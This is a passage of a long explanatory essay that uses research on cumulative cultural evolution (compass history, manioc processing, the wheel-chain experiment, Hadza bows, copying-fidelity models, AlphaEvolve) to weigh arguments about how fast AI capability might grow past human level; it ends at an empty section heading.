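# Cumulative cultural evolution as a reference class for AI takeoff

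## What cumulative cultural evolution is and why it bears on AI takeoff

Cumulative cultural evolution is the repeated improvement of skills, tools or ideas as people copy them, change them and pass them on. Anthropologists, biologists and psychologists use the concept to explain how humans came to depend on knowledge that no single person could have worked out alone, from Kalahari hunting methods to quantum physics. Some writers on artificial intelligence use it to forecast how AI capability will grow once it reaches roughly the human level, because the growth of human culture is one of the few precedents they have.

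### The dispute over takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. People have argued about its shape since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it. Scott Alexander retells the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which many people invent many things over decades, with each invention building on earlier ones. Yudkowsky thought that more computing power and the work of the new AI systems themselves would take AI from human-like to unimaginably superintelligent within a few hours to a few years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side, though he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

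Writers often call these two pictures slow and fast takeoff, but the labels are misleading because writers define them differently. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. The AI safety textbook of CeSIA, a French research centre, defines a slow takeoff as gradual improvement over months or years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Christiano proposed a test that doesn't depend on these labels, which is whether world output will double within a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, so even the takeoff Christiano calls slow would include a period of growth about six times faster than today's.

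Progress is continuous when it comes in steps that the earlier trend would lead one to expect, and discontinuous when it jumps far above that trend. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (AI Impacts, 2018; AGI is artificial general intelligence) measures a jump by how many years of past progress would have produced the same gain. If a score had risen by one point a year and then rose by ten points at once, that would be a ten-year discontinuity. A very steep curve can still be continuous if it was already steepening in a way that forecasters could have extended. AI Impacts thought large discontinuities were extremely rare in technology generally and knew of no compelling argument for treating AI as an exception, but it considered the question open.

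In a gradual takeoff, as Alexander explains, people see the change coming, can test systems that fall slightly short of human ability, and have time to involve governments. In a sudden takeoff, they get little warning, and their method for keeping the system safe must work without trial and error on weaker versions.

### Evolution, technology and the choice of a reference class

There are no earlier AI takeoffs to extrapolate from, so both sides argue from other kinds of cases. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to forecast from. To estimate how long a bridge will take to build, for example, a forecaster can look up how long other bridges took. It is much less clear which past cases are similar enough to an AI takeoff.

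Biological evolution seems to suggest a sudden jump in capability. Humans split from their common ancestor with chimpanzees only about seven million years ago, after several hundred million years of animal evolution, and have since developed language, mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that natural selection was not mainly selecting for skill with technology, so a late and sudden gain in that skill is weak evidence about AI systems whose developers select for usefulness all along.

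Ordinary technologies such as ships, computers and chess engines improved gradually, which seems to suggest that AI will too. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argues that progress is gradual because a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to make, so somebody will make it first. Yudkowsky replies that the Hiroshima bomb and the Wright brothers' aeroplane had no nearly-as-good predecessors. He adds that the smooth progress of the past came from researchers who thought at human speed, and that AI may remove this limit.

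Alexander calls this exchange "reference class tennis", an old phrase, because AI can be compared with so many things that either side can get the result it wants. In his parody, one side argues that AI will be slow because its metal case makes it like a turtle. The two serious comparisons also have more specific weaknesses. AI differs from the chimpanzee in that people build it on purpose, and from ships in that it can help build better AI systems.

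Human culture has something of both properties. People often change their tools deliberately, and some of what they hand on improves the people who receive it. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, give the example of reading and writing, cultural inventions that seem to increase intelligence, which may in turn speed up further invention. Culture also produces adaptive tools much faster than genetic evolution produces adaptive bodies (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, *The cultural evolution of technology*). These are reasons to look at culture closely, but they don't yet justify forecasting from it, because a forecaster who merely added it to the list would only be offering another competing reference class.

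### Cultural evolution

In this literature, culture means whatever people or other animals learn from one another. Social learning is learning from others, by watching or imitating them, being taught by them or reading what they wrote. Asocial learning is learning alone, by trial and error or by thinking.

Mesoudi's *Cultural Evolution* (2011) sets out three preconditions for Darwin's argument in *The Origin of Species*: variation, competition and inheritance. Finches differ in beak size, some finches leave more offspring than others, and the offspring resemble their parents. Cultural evolution works the same way, with social learning in place of genetic inheritance. Fishermen knot their nets in different ways, some ways spread at the expense of others, and apprentices learn the ones they see. Selection here means any process that makes some variants spread more than others, whether or not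 anyone intends it.

Some researchers give selection a smaller role. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, distinguishes the "standard model", which centres on selection by learners who prefer, for example, prestigious people or the majority, from cultural attraction theory. The latter holds that people mostly reconstruct stories and techniques rather than copy them, and that versions come to resemble one another because minds reconstruct them in similar ways. The disagreement is partly about which kinds of culture one has in mind. A ghost story may drift towards whatever is easiest to remember, but a recipe for steel cannot drift far and still yield steel.

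Cultural evolution does not by itself imply progress, so it must meet a further condition to count as cumulative. First names, for example, rise and fall in popularity as parents copy other parents, in a pattern consistent with random drift.

### Four criteria

Mesoudi and Thornton wrote their review because researchers were using the term in several senses at once, so that some found cumulative culture in pigeons and crows while others held it to be the very thing that sets humans apart. They propose a minimum that a population must meet:

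1. Someone changes a behaviour, or a product of behaviour such as a tool. Usually this comes from asocial learning, though a copying error will do. Without new variants there is only stasis.
2. Other individuals or groups acquire the changed version by social learning. Otherwise it dies with its inventor.
3. The new version improves performance, by whatever standard its users apply: a sharper blade, a shorter route, a more attractive dress. This excludes the first names.
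4. The three steps repeat, so that one improvement follows another. This excludes the useful trick that spreads and then stays as it is. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, and there the tradition ends.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello compared cumulative cultural evolution to a ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns in only one direction. Each generation keeps the improvements of the last one and builds on them.

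Some definitions are stricter. The handbook chapter *Cultural Evolution* (2015) counts culture as cumulative only when what people pass on is more complex and better adapted than anything one individual without culture could devise in a lifetime. Mesoudi and Thornton regard this as a result of certain kinds of cumulative culture and leave it out of their minimum criteria. The threshold is also very hard to test, because anyone asked to invent something alone in a laboratory has already spent a lifetime learning from others.

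### The mariner's compass

Boyd and Richerson, in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, use the compass to argue against a view they attribute to the psychologist Steven Pinker, that the ingenuity of cultural products comes from the minds that invent them and the spread of ideas explains only which ones become popular. Their history follows Joseph Needham, the historian of Chinese science. Chinese diviners placed polished spoons of magnetite, a naturally magnetic mineral, on smooth surfaces, where they turned to point in a constant direction. Later, Chinese sailors floated magnetized needles on water. In 1088 the scholar Shen Kuo complained that the floating needle was unsteady and recommended hanging it from a single fibre of new silk, attached with a dab of wax, somewhere out of the wind (quoted in IEEE REACH, *Early Maritime Navigation Background Information*, 2016). Chinese seamen eventually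 balanced the needle on an upright pin.

Europeans adopted this dry compass in the late Middle Ages. They then attached the magnets to a card marked with 32 points and mounted the compass in front of the helmsman, with a mark on the case for the ship's bow, so that he could steer to within 1/64 of a circle. The Christian Science Monitor's *The compass came from many directions* credits the card to unknown, probably Italian, inventors. Makers replaced the box's iron nails with brass screws, which do not pull on the needle, placed adjustable iron balls beside the compass to cancel the ship's magnetism, and filled the bowl with a thick liquid to steady the card against the ship's motion. Boyd and Richerson also place the gimbals, pivoted rings that keep the bowl level, at this late stage. But J. Gregory Dill, in *Ocean Navigator*, finds them in a compass that the Spanish navigator Martín Cortés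 described in the 16th century, so the order of the steps was evidently less tidy than a short history suggests.

The compass easily meets the criteria. New variants kept appearing (spoon, floating needle, silk thread, pin), though some were bad. In the 18th century a showman named Knight sold compasses that James Cook judged "far too delicate", according to Times Higher Education's *'Ship's soul' still points the way*. Makers and sailors learned the good designs from each other and from books such as Cortés's. The second criterion could fail only at the link between China and Europe, since Europeans who had discovered the needle independently would have started a separate lineage, but in both accounts the practice travelled west. Compasses became steadier and more accurate at sea, which any sailor would recognise as an improvement. The steps repeated over centuries among people who mostly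 did not know one another, and early contributors had no idea of later developments such as the 32-point card and the iron hull.

### Improvement that stops and improvement that does not

Some animals may meet the same four criteria. In an experiment by Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro, which Mesoudi and Thornton describe, a homing pigeon learned a route over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with an untrained partner. The experimenters then replaced the experienced bird with another novice, and repeated this through five "generations". The chains ended with shorter routes than those of lone birds or unchanging pairs. Whether this amounts to cumulative culture remains controversial. *Cumulative route improvements spontaneously emerge in artificial navigators* (2024) gives one rival explanation, that each animal attends to what others do and then reinvents a solution already within its reach.

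Even if the pigeons do qualify, their improvement has a ceiling, because no route is shorter than a straight line. Mesoudi and Thornton therefore list five further features, which they find in human culture and so far in no other species. Later traits can depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic. Lineages can branch, and traits from separate branches can combine. A trait can take on a new function, and a new product can create new demand, as the motor car did for rubber tyres. The compass also illustrates the last two. Diviners used it before navigators did, and iron-built ships, themselves a product of cultural evolution, often made the old compass useless until makers found ways to correct it.

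Mesoudi and Thornton suspect that only these extra features explain the ecological success of humans. If so, AI capability will not necessarily keep climbing just because AI development is cumulative. Cumulative improvement runs out on any one fixed task and can continue only where solutions open up new tasks or new combinations.

### What a comparison has to compare

Whether a process of improvement works more like biological evolution or more like engineering depends on where its variants come from, how they are selected, and how they are passed on. In biology, mutations arise without regard to need, survival and reproduction select among them, and genes pass on the result. An engineer proposes a change because she expects it to help, tests it against a specification, and passes on drawings and measurements. Cultural evolution falls somewhere between the two. Boyd and Richerson argue that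 innovations are not random like mutations, but that until recently they came only in small steps. The development of the compass became more like engineering over time. The people who first improved it are unknown, but by the 19th century the British Admiralty had a Compass Committee, whose studies led to an official standard model.

AI could alter all three features of culture. *Machine culture*, a perspective article on culture that machines mediate or generate, argues that recommender algorithms already change what people learn and from whom, that people now learn from chatbots, and that machines contribute new cultural variants, from game strategies to scientific results. The article concerns AI's effect on human culture, whereas the forecasting question is whether the known dynamics of culture predict the shape of AI capability growth.

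Theory alone does not settle how cumulative cultural evolution proceeds over time. Mesoudi and Thornton review models in which each trait depends on earlier ones, so newcomers have ever more to learn and accumulation may slow down. In other models they review, traits recombine and their number often grows exponentially, or small populations lose complex skills. Jansson describes cultural systems that stay stable for long periods and then change quickly once their parts no longer fit together.

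The answer also depends on what one plots. The clockmaker John Harrison worked for 37 years on a timekeeper that would let ships find their longitude. By Boyd and Richerson's figures, the version he delivered in 1759 kept time to better than a fortieth of a second a day, when the best watches of the period were off by a minute. A graph of watch accuracy would show this as a jump of more than two thousandfold, while a graph of Harrison's own sea clocks would show it as the last in a series, each smaller and better than the one before. Although he invented some of its parts himself, he also used every standard clockmaking device and borrowed tricks from other trades.

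## How blind cultural variation is and how deliberate its selection

John Harrison knew what he wanted from a clock and could measure how far he still was from it. Many of the people who improved tools before him had neither a clear goal nor a way to measure their progress. People often have good reasons for what they try, and often nobody decides which version will spread. Both halves of a common view of culture are therefore sometimes false. That view places culture between biological evolution and engineering, with blind variation like the first and guided selection like the second. It holds that people try things without knowing what will work and then deliberately keep whatever did.

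### What blind and guided mean

The psychologist Donald Campbell made "blind variation" a technical term in a 1960 article on creative thought. A variation is blind if whoever produces it does not know beforehand whether it will succeed. Campbell also required that the circumstances of the moment not influence which trials come up, that the right trial be no more likely than the wrong ones, and that nobody use the direction of one error to correct the next attempt.

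A search can be blind without being random. Suppose a thief tries 0000, then 0001, then 0002 on a four-digit combination lock. His next attempt is predictable, but his search is blind because he has no reason to think 0002 likelier than 8715. A second thief writes the birthdays of the owner's family on slips of paper and draws them from a hat. His order is random, but his search is guided, because he has left out thousands of numbers that he has reason to think are wrong. Genetic mutations are blind in the same sense as the first thief's attempts. Some kinds happen much more often than others, but none happens more often because the animal needs it.

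Blindness can also come in degrees. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, rates each idea from 0 to 1 on how likely the person was at the outset to produce it, how useful it turns out to be, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. The product of the three ratings measures how "sighted" the idea was. The first thief's correct combination scores 0 because he knew nothing about it in advance, and the owner's scores 1. Nobody can measure these quantities for a Stone Age toolmaker, so the formula is mainly useful as a reminder that most real inventors fall between the thief and the owner.

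Boyd and Richerson gave guided variation its standard definition in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). A learner copies a behaviour, improves it by learning on her own, and passes on the improved version. In a simple form of their model, she inherits a behaviour *x*, her own experience points towards a best value *H*, and she ends up at *x* + *a*(*H* − *x*), where *a* is the weight she gives to her own experience. If *a* is 0.1, each generation closes a tenth of the remaining gap, and after ten generations the population has closed about 65 per cent of the original gap. This happens without any selection, so the population would improve even if everyone started with the same behaviour.

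In biased copying, the cultural counterpart of selection, learners favour some variants, or some people, over others, so it works only if people already differ. If a fraction *p* of the population uses the better of two variants, and *B* measures how strongly learners prefer it, the fraction grows by *B* × *p*(1 − *p*) in each generation. With *B* at 0.1, a variant that one person in a hundred uses gains a tenth of a percentage point, while one that half the population uses gains two and a half points. Over time this produces an S-curve. The behavioural scientist Daniel Nettle (2017) describes a similar curve for the acceptance of an idea in *Hanging On To The Edges*, with a long slow rise, a phase of rapid spread and a slow conversion of the last non-believers.

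The bias can take several forms. A learner may try two fish hooks and keep the one that catches more, use whichever hook most people use, or copy everything the best fisherman does, including his choice of hook. In the first case she judges the hook itself, but in the last she judges the fisherman and adopts his hook without testing it.

### Four combinations

Selection is deliberate when somebody keeps a variant because of the quality that is improving, and unintended when the variant spreads for some other reason. Variation can also be blind or guided, which gives four kinds of case.

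| | Unintended selection | Deliberate selection |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind variation** | Manioc detoxification | Animal breeding |
| **Guided variation** | Improved tools that spread because people imitate the successful | Aircraft design |

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that releases cyanide when crushed. *Why "Bitter" Cassava?* (Wilson and Dufour, 2002) reports that the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon grow mainly high-cyanide varieties even though low-cyanide ones are available. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women make the high-cyanide roots safe. They scrape, grate and wash the roots, separate the liquid from the solids and boil it, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Henrich argues that if a mother dropped the steps that seemed unnecessary, the much shorter procedure would still remove the bitter taste and leave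 her more time for her children. Years or decades later her family would develop chronic cyanide poisoning, and she would have little chance of tracing it to her cooking. Henrich calls such steps "causally opaque". On his account, nobody worked out what the later steps were for, and the full procedure survived because people copied it faithfully and those who did so stayed healthier.

This is partly a reconstruction, since nobody knows how ancient Amazonians discovered the method. Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, question whether the case shows people copying opaque traditions uncritically. Cooks can taste bitterness, which gives them a reason for some of the steps and a rough way to test them. Henrich's example depends on the steps that remain once the bitterness has gone. The last part of the manioc procedure therefore fits the blind and unintended corner better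 than the first.

Animal breeders choose deliberately among variants that they cannot produce on demand. In *The Origin of Species*, Darwin reports that the pigeon breeder John Sebright said he could produce any given feather in three years but needed six for a head and beak. Sebright waited for birds that happened to vary in the right direction and chose which ones to mate. Darwin also described a less deliberate form, "unconscious selection", in which people keep their best dogs and breed from them without intending to change the breed, but the breed still changes over generations.

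The third combination is common wherever people make their own equipment. A hunter shortens his arrows because he thinks they will fly better, and he is right. The younger men copy his arrows, and perhaps his face paint, because he regularly comes home with meat. He guided the variation, but nobody compared arrow lengths. Copying successful people saves each learner the trouble of testing, but it can spread useless traits along with useful ones.

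Both variation and selection look deliberate in aircraft design. *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), by the aeronautical engineer and historian of technology Walter Vincenti, includes a case study of the propeller tests that William Durand and Everett Lesley began at Stanford in 1916. No theory of the time could predict which propeller would be best for a given aeroplane. Durand and Lesley knew which features were worth varying but not which combination would perform best, so they systematically varied the pitch and shape of the blades, measured each model in a wind tunnel, and published the results for designers to choose from.

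For this reason Vincenti adopted Campbell's word "blind". He argued that engineers are blind to the extent that they go beyond what they already know, however much they know at the start. Their advantage over the manioc cook is in how they select. They can use calculations and wind tunnels in place of flight tests to discard a bad wing before anyone builds it.

### The wheel experiment

Two hypotheses differ on how much people understand of the things they improve. According to the cognitive niche hypothesis, people invent and refine tools within a lifetime because they understand cause and effect. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, technology improves through many small, often poorly understood changes that accumulate as people copy one another.

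In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested the second hypothesis in Lille. They built a wheel with four spokes and a weight that could slide along each spoke. Each student had five trials to get the wheel down a one-metre sloping track as fast as possible. The student chose the positions of the weights on a computer, an experimenter set them on the real wheel, and the computer showed the speed. Each weight had 12 possible positions, which made 20,736 possible settings. The students were in 14 chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two settings and their speeds before starting. Everyone's pay depended partly on how well the next person did.

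Two things determine the wheel's speed. It spins up more easily if the weights are near the axle, and it starts better if the top and right-hand weights are further out than the others. After the five trials, each student predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would be faster, or that there would be no difference.

On their last trial, first-generation students averaged 123.6 metres an hour and fifth-generation students averaged 145.7, which cut the time for the track from 29 seconds to about 25. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154. Scores on the understanding test stayed about the same, at 4.60 out of ten in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth. In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters, and their wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered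 both principles, while 32 received one that covered a single principle. Those 32 understood that principle better than students without a theory did, but they understood the other principle worse, apparently because the theory narrowed what they tried.

Wheels can evidently improve without any gain in understanding, but the students' variation was not blind. They strongly favoured settings with the centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, which is where it helps. Derex and his colleagues said that these intuitions certainly sped up the improvement. The cognitive scientist Olivier Morin wrote in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* that "Learners do not tinker at random". Selection was also about as deliberate as it can be, because the students knew the goal and got an exact measurement within a minute, whereas a manioc cook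 may wait twenty years for feedback. Nobody worked alone for 25 trials, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from handing the wheel on and how much from more attempts.

François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon disputed the result. He recalls in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that they noticed a flaw in the understanding test. The answer "no difference" was always wrong, and students who expected the three answers to be right equally often would have chosen it about a third of the time. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues replicated the experiment in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021). They removed the "no difference" option, wrote longer tests of 24 questions and added a control group who had never handled the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. They concluded that technical reasoning,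 the ability to reason about physical objects without necessarily putting the reasoning into words, helps people acquire and improve technology. Osiurak and Reynaud had already argued in *The elephant in the room* that research on cumulative culture paid too much attention to social skills such as imitation and too little to technical reasoning.

Neither side's data show whether understanding improves the wheels or better wheels improve understanding. Someone late in the chain inherits better wheels, and may understand more because she has seen them. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, a later paper from the Lyon group, offers more direct evidence. It reports an experiment in which students received only partial or degraded information from their predecessors. The wheel still improved and understanding still rose, which is hard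 to explain if people only copy wheels and keep the best ones. Defenders of the Lille study replied that they had never denied that reasoning plays a role, only that improvement must be accompanied by understanding.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a repeat of the experiment by a third team, with 90 participants at Gothenburg. Wheel speed showed the same general rise as in the first two groups' experiments. People often did slightly worse on their first trial than their predecessor had done, which suggests that they explored before trusting what they had inherited. The team argues that the experiment can show what people do but not how they think. If that is right, the dispute over understanding needs different evidence, though the improvement in the wheels is well established.

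### The Hadza bow

Because students playing with an unfamiliar wheel differ greatly from people who depend on their tools, Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood asked Hadza hunters in northern Tanzania about their bows. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), they interviewed 64 skilled bow makers aged 15 to 77 in five camps and asked them to predict how small modifications would affect the arrow's speed or the bow's noise. For example, they asked whether the arrow would fly faster if the string sat further from the inside of the bow. They then compared the answers with findings from engineering research and experiments.

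The Hadza bow makers understood only some of the trade-offs in bow design, and some of their choices seemed to follow custom rather than performance. Older men did not know significantly more than younger ones, and no group of experts stood out, even though more than 95 per cent of the men own a bow and hunters use bows to get most of the meat in their diet. If men do not learn why their bows work from decades of use, individual learning probably did not produce the whole design.

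The interviews are limited evidence about origins. A maker may have practical knowledge that he cannot put into words, and the people who first improved the bow may have understood something that their descendants no longer need to know. Harris did not choose between the two hypotheses. He said that they need not exclude each other, and that some features of the equipment were more likely than others to be accompanied by causal knowledge. Variation may thus be guided for some features of a tool and blind for others.

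### Whether culture is Darwinian

Some critics think guided variation alone makes cultural evolution a bad theory. The psychologist Liane Gabora (2024), in *How Does Culture Evolve?*, argues that natural selection explains change only to the extent that new variants arise at random. If something steers the variants, that explains the change, and selection plays only a minor part. She adds that people pass on culture they acquire in life, whereas children don't inherit a parent's tattoos. Culture also combines things with no common ancestor, as in a Mickey Mouse alarm clock, while crosses between distant species usually fail. A good analogy can quickly produce a change that would take natural selection generations. She proposes instead that each person's whole view of the world evolves as people reorganise it for themselves and through contact with others.

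Darwinians have given several answers. Mesoudi (2007), in *Foresight in cultural evolution*, argues that critics confuse foresight with clairvoyance. An engineer who expects her bridge to stand is making a prediction, and selection still operates because some predictions fail. Stein and Lipton, in *Where Guesses Come From*, concede that heuristics direct much of the variation in human knowledge. They compare these heuristics to biological preadaptations, features that already exist when a new use for them arises. Campbell went further and held that all such guidance must come from earlier blind trials. As *The Principle of Blind Variation* restates his argument, even good reasons for trying one thing before another come from past trial and error.

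Campbell may well be right that guidance ultimately comes from earlier blind variation and selection, but this doesn't help much with a forecast, because a person who has inherited a thousand years of trial and error searches faster than one who has not. Gabora's point about speed still holds after the Darwinian replies. Her claim that guided variation rules out a Darwinian theory is weaker, because Boyd and Richerson included guided variation in their models from the start, alongside biased copying.

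In *Blind and incremental or directed and disruptive?* (2021), Mesoudi, one of the four designers of the wheel experiment, argues that directed cultural variation is no reason to dismiss cultural evolution. He also argues that researchers in his own field are wrong to insist that variation is blind and that only selection gives cultural change direction. He thinks variation is directed in various ways and wants more research on the sources of that direction. In another 2021 article, he makes a similar case that the mechanisms of the standard model and cultural attraction theory are compatible.

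In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that culture began as a thoroughly Darwinian process, in which words and habits spread without anyone understanding why they were useful, and gradually became less Darwinian as people came to understand and plan more. He compares a termite mound with a church that looks like one, Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família in Barcelona. No termite has a plan of the mound, while Gaudí had drawings, arguments and a purpose. Dennett places most culture somewhere between the two.

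Dennett's account fits the compass, which passed from diviners and anonymous sailors to an Admiralty committee, but it fits less well as a general rule. Drug companies have deliberately gone back to near-blind variation because testing has become so cheap. They screen large libraries of chemical compounds against a disease target, often with little idea which will work. The level of detail also matters, because different patterns of explanation become relevant at different "grains" of analysis (Godfrey-Smith 2012, *Darwinism and cultural change*). For example, a single designer may look wholly rational while her industry as a whole looks like many people making competing guesses.

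### Code that a model proposes and a score selects

Dennett thought that people were now handing design back to processes that nobody fully understands, including machine learning. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, borrows openly from evolution to search for better computer programs. A person supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs and their scores from a database into a prompt, and Google's Gemini language models propose changes. It then runs the changed programs and stores promising ones for later prompts. The database keeps some unusual programs as well as the best, because a search that builds only on the current best program tends to stop improving.

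Selection in AlphaEvolve is deliberate, but most of the deliberation happens at the start, when someone writes the evaluator. After that, the system selects candidates automatically by score, so a program that scores well will survive even if it does badly on something the evaluator doesn't measure.

Variation in AlphaEvolve is more guided than in older evolutionary programming, which changed code through random edits and recombinations that mostly made it worse. Its language model has learned from a vast amount of human code and proposes edits a programmer might try. The model is also given the scores of earlier attempts, which breaks Campbell's rule against learning from errors. But it can't identify in advance which edit will work, so the system needs many of them. In DeepMind's own comparison, its 2023 system FunSearch used millions of language model samples, while AlphaEvolve needed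 thousands. This gives a rough idea of how much guidance has improved, but AlphaEvolve also had stronger models, richer prompts and the ability to change whole files instead of a single function. Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve, released later in 2025, needed only about 150 attempts to find a record solution to a problem of packing circles into a square.

The results look like engineering research in a field that people have already studied extensively. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about three quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. It found a new way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. It also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, the models that propose its changes, which shortened their training by about 1 per cent.

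On the grid, AlphaEvolve belongs with aircraft design, and it most closely resembles Durand and Lesley's work on propellers. In both cases the variations are informed guesses, and a test that is easy to run selects among them. The model's guesses are a product of culture, because it learned to make them from code that people wrote, tested and kept. Ordinary neural network training is even further from blind search. Each adjustment moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error, much as Boyd and Richerson's learner moves a fraction of the way towards *H*.

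### One point or a range

Culture varies too much across these cases to be treated as a single point halfway between evolution and engineering. Manioc processing and aircraft design are both cumulative culture, but they differ in how blind the variation is and how deliberate the selection is. A field can also move in either direction, as the compass and drug screening did. Even for a single bow, Hadza makers apparently understand some features and take others on trust. Blind variation with guided selection describes animal breeding and drug screening well, but it describes manioc, arrows and aeroplanes badly.

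A forecaster who uses culture as a reference class for AI therefore has to say which part of culture she means. Arrows and manioc are poor matches on selection, since AI developers constantly measure their systems and keep what scores well. Christiano stresses the same difference between AI and the evolution of humans. The closest matches are fields where informed people try many things and test them with little effort, such as aircraft design and parts of modern science. AI research has probably moved towards the guided end of that group as its tools have improved. The grid does not show whether such a mixture implies a growth curve halfway between those of evolution and engineering.

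Selection is also more deliberate in some parts of AI research than in others. Methods like AlphaEvolve's work where someone can write an evaluator, such as one that measures the speed of a calculation or counts the multiplications in an algorithm. Nobody has a score as reliable and easy to compute for whether a research direction is promising, or whether a system will behave well in situations its developers did not foresee. Developers judge these questions for themselves and copy whatever seems to have worked for other laboratories, which makes them more like the young hunters who copied the arrows along with the face paint.

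## Copying fidelity, loss of skills and the ratchet

A young hunter who copies his teacher's face paint along with his arrows loses little, but if he copies the arrows badly, his own apprentices may never see a good one. Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Studying Cumulative Cultural Evolution in the Laboratory*, quote Tomasello's definition of cumulative cultural evolution, which requires creative invention and also "faithful social transmission that can work as a ratchet to prevent slippage backward". They add that human populations have seldom lost skills, and that the best-known exception is the decline of the toolkit in Tasmania. The true rate of loss is probably higher than the known cases suggest, since nobody records the improvements that died with their inventors.

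### What a few points of fidelity are worth

Copying fidelity is the chance that a learner acquires a skill intact. Suppose a master teaches one apprentice, who later teaches one apprentice of her own, and so on, and each handover succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that the skill is lost at the *k*th handover is *p*^(*k*−1) × (1 − *p*), so the skill lasts 1/(1 − *p*) handovers on average, counting the one that fails. That is 10 handovers at 90 per cent fidelity, 20 at 95 per cent and 100 at 99 per cent.

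Complicated skills are harder to keep. If a basket takes 20 steps and a learner gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, she gets the whole basket right only 82 per cent of the time, and the technique lasts five or six handovers on average. At 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, it lasts about 50.

These figures concern a single skill. How a group's whole stock of skills changes depends on where new skills come from. If the group invents one skill per generation, however many it already has, the stock rises until losses equal inventions, which happens at 1/(1 − *p*) skills. Better copying raises this ceiling but does not remove it. The stock can grow without limit only if existing skills lead to new ones. If each skill leads on average to *g* new ones per generation, the stock multiplies by *p* + *g* every generation. With *g* at 0.05, a group that copies at 90 per cent loses a twentieth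 of its skills each generation, a group at 95 per cent keeps the same number, and a group at 99 per cent gains 4 per cent and doubles its stock in about 18 generations.

So there can be a threshold at which a small gain in fidelity turns decline into growth. This part of the argument interests people who expect a sudden AI takeoff, but growth is slowest just above the threshold. If the threshold lies between 95 and 96 per cent, a group that moves from one to the other switches from long-run decline to long-run growth, but hardly anyone would notice for several generations.

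### The Lewis and Laland model

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a richer version of this bookkeeping in a computer simulation. They represented higher copying fidelity as a lower rate of trait loss in the group, rather than simulating people copying one another, because earlier modelling by Magnus Enquist and colleagues had found that traits last exponentially longer as copying improves.

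Each simulated group starts with two of ten possible "seed traits", basic inventions that don't depend on any others. At each of 5,000 steps, one of four things happens: someone invents a seed trait, someone combines two existing traits, someone modifies one, or the group loses one. Every trait has a usefulness score. A modified trait starts with the score of the original, and a combined trait with the higher score of its two sources, in both cases raised or lowered by a small random amount. The group tends to lose its less useful traits first.

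In Lewis and Laland's model, culture accumulated only when the probability of loss was 0.5 or less. It accumulated a little at 0.5, while at 0.4 there were far more traits, and they were more complex and more useful. Lewis and Laland combined the number, complexity and usefulness of traits into one measure. By itself, the rate of loss explained 75 per cent of the variation in this measure, the rate of combination 30 per cent and the rate of modification about 10 per cent. The rate of novel invention had no significant effect.

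Some of this follows from the set-up. Every step adds a trait or removes one, so a group that spends more than half its steps on losses must lose traits overall. Lewis and Laland checked for this with a second set of simulations in which the four rates varied independently. Loss was still the most important, though modification now mattered more than combination. But the 0.5 is a share of events and can't be translated into a success rate for apprentices. Lewis and Laland say that no data exist on the fidelity of different kinds of social learning. Their "large jump" between 0.5 and 0.4 is a difference between groups' averages over the last thousand steps, so it doesn't show how abruptly any one group changed.

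High fidelity was necessary for growth in the model, but whether growth continued depended on the kind of creativity. In the version where events come more often as a group acquires more traits, the number of traits grew exponentially in some groups with a loss rate of 0.4 and levelled off in others with the same loss rate. In the groups that levelled off, novel invention was common and combination and modification were rare. Growth probably stopped there because there are only ten seed traits to invent, and once a group had them all, combination and modification could not keep up with the losses.

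*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* describes a different simulation, in which brain size and social learning evolve together, and also finds a threshold. Fidelity has to exceed 85 per cent if most animals already learn from one another, and has to be close to 100 per cent if they mostly learn alone, though the paper warns that its assumptions may exaggerate these figures. The models therefore all have a threshold, but they give little indication of where it lies. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, uses the fidelity result in an argument about the rise of AI based on the rise of humans.

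### Paper planes and spaghetti towers

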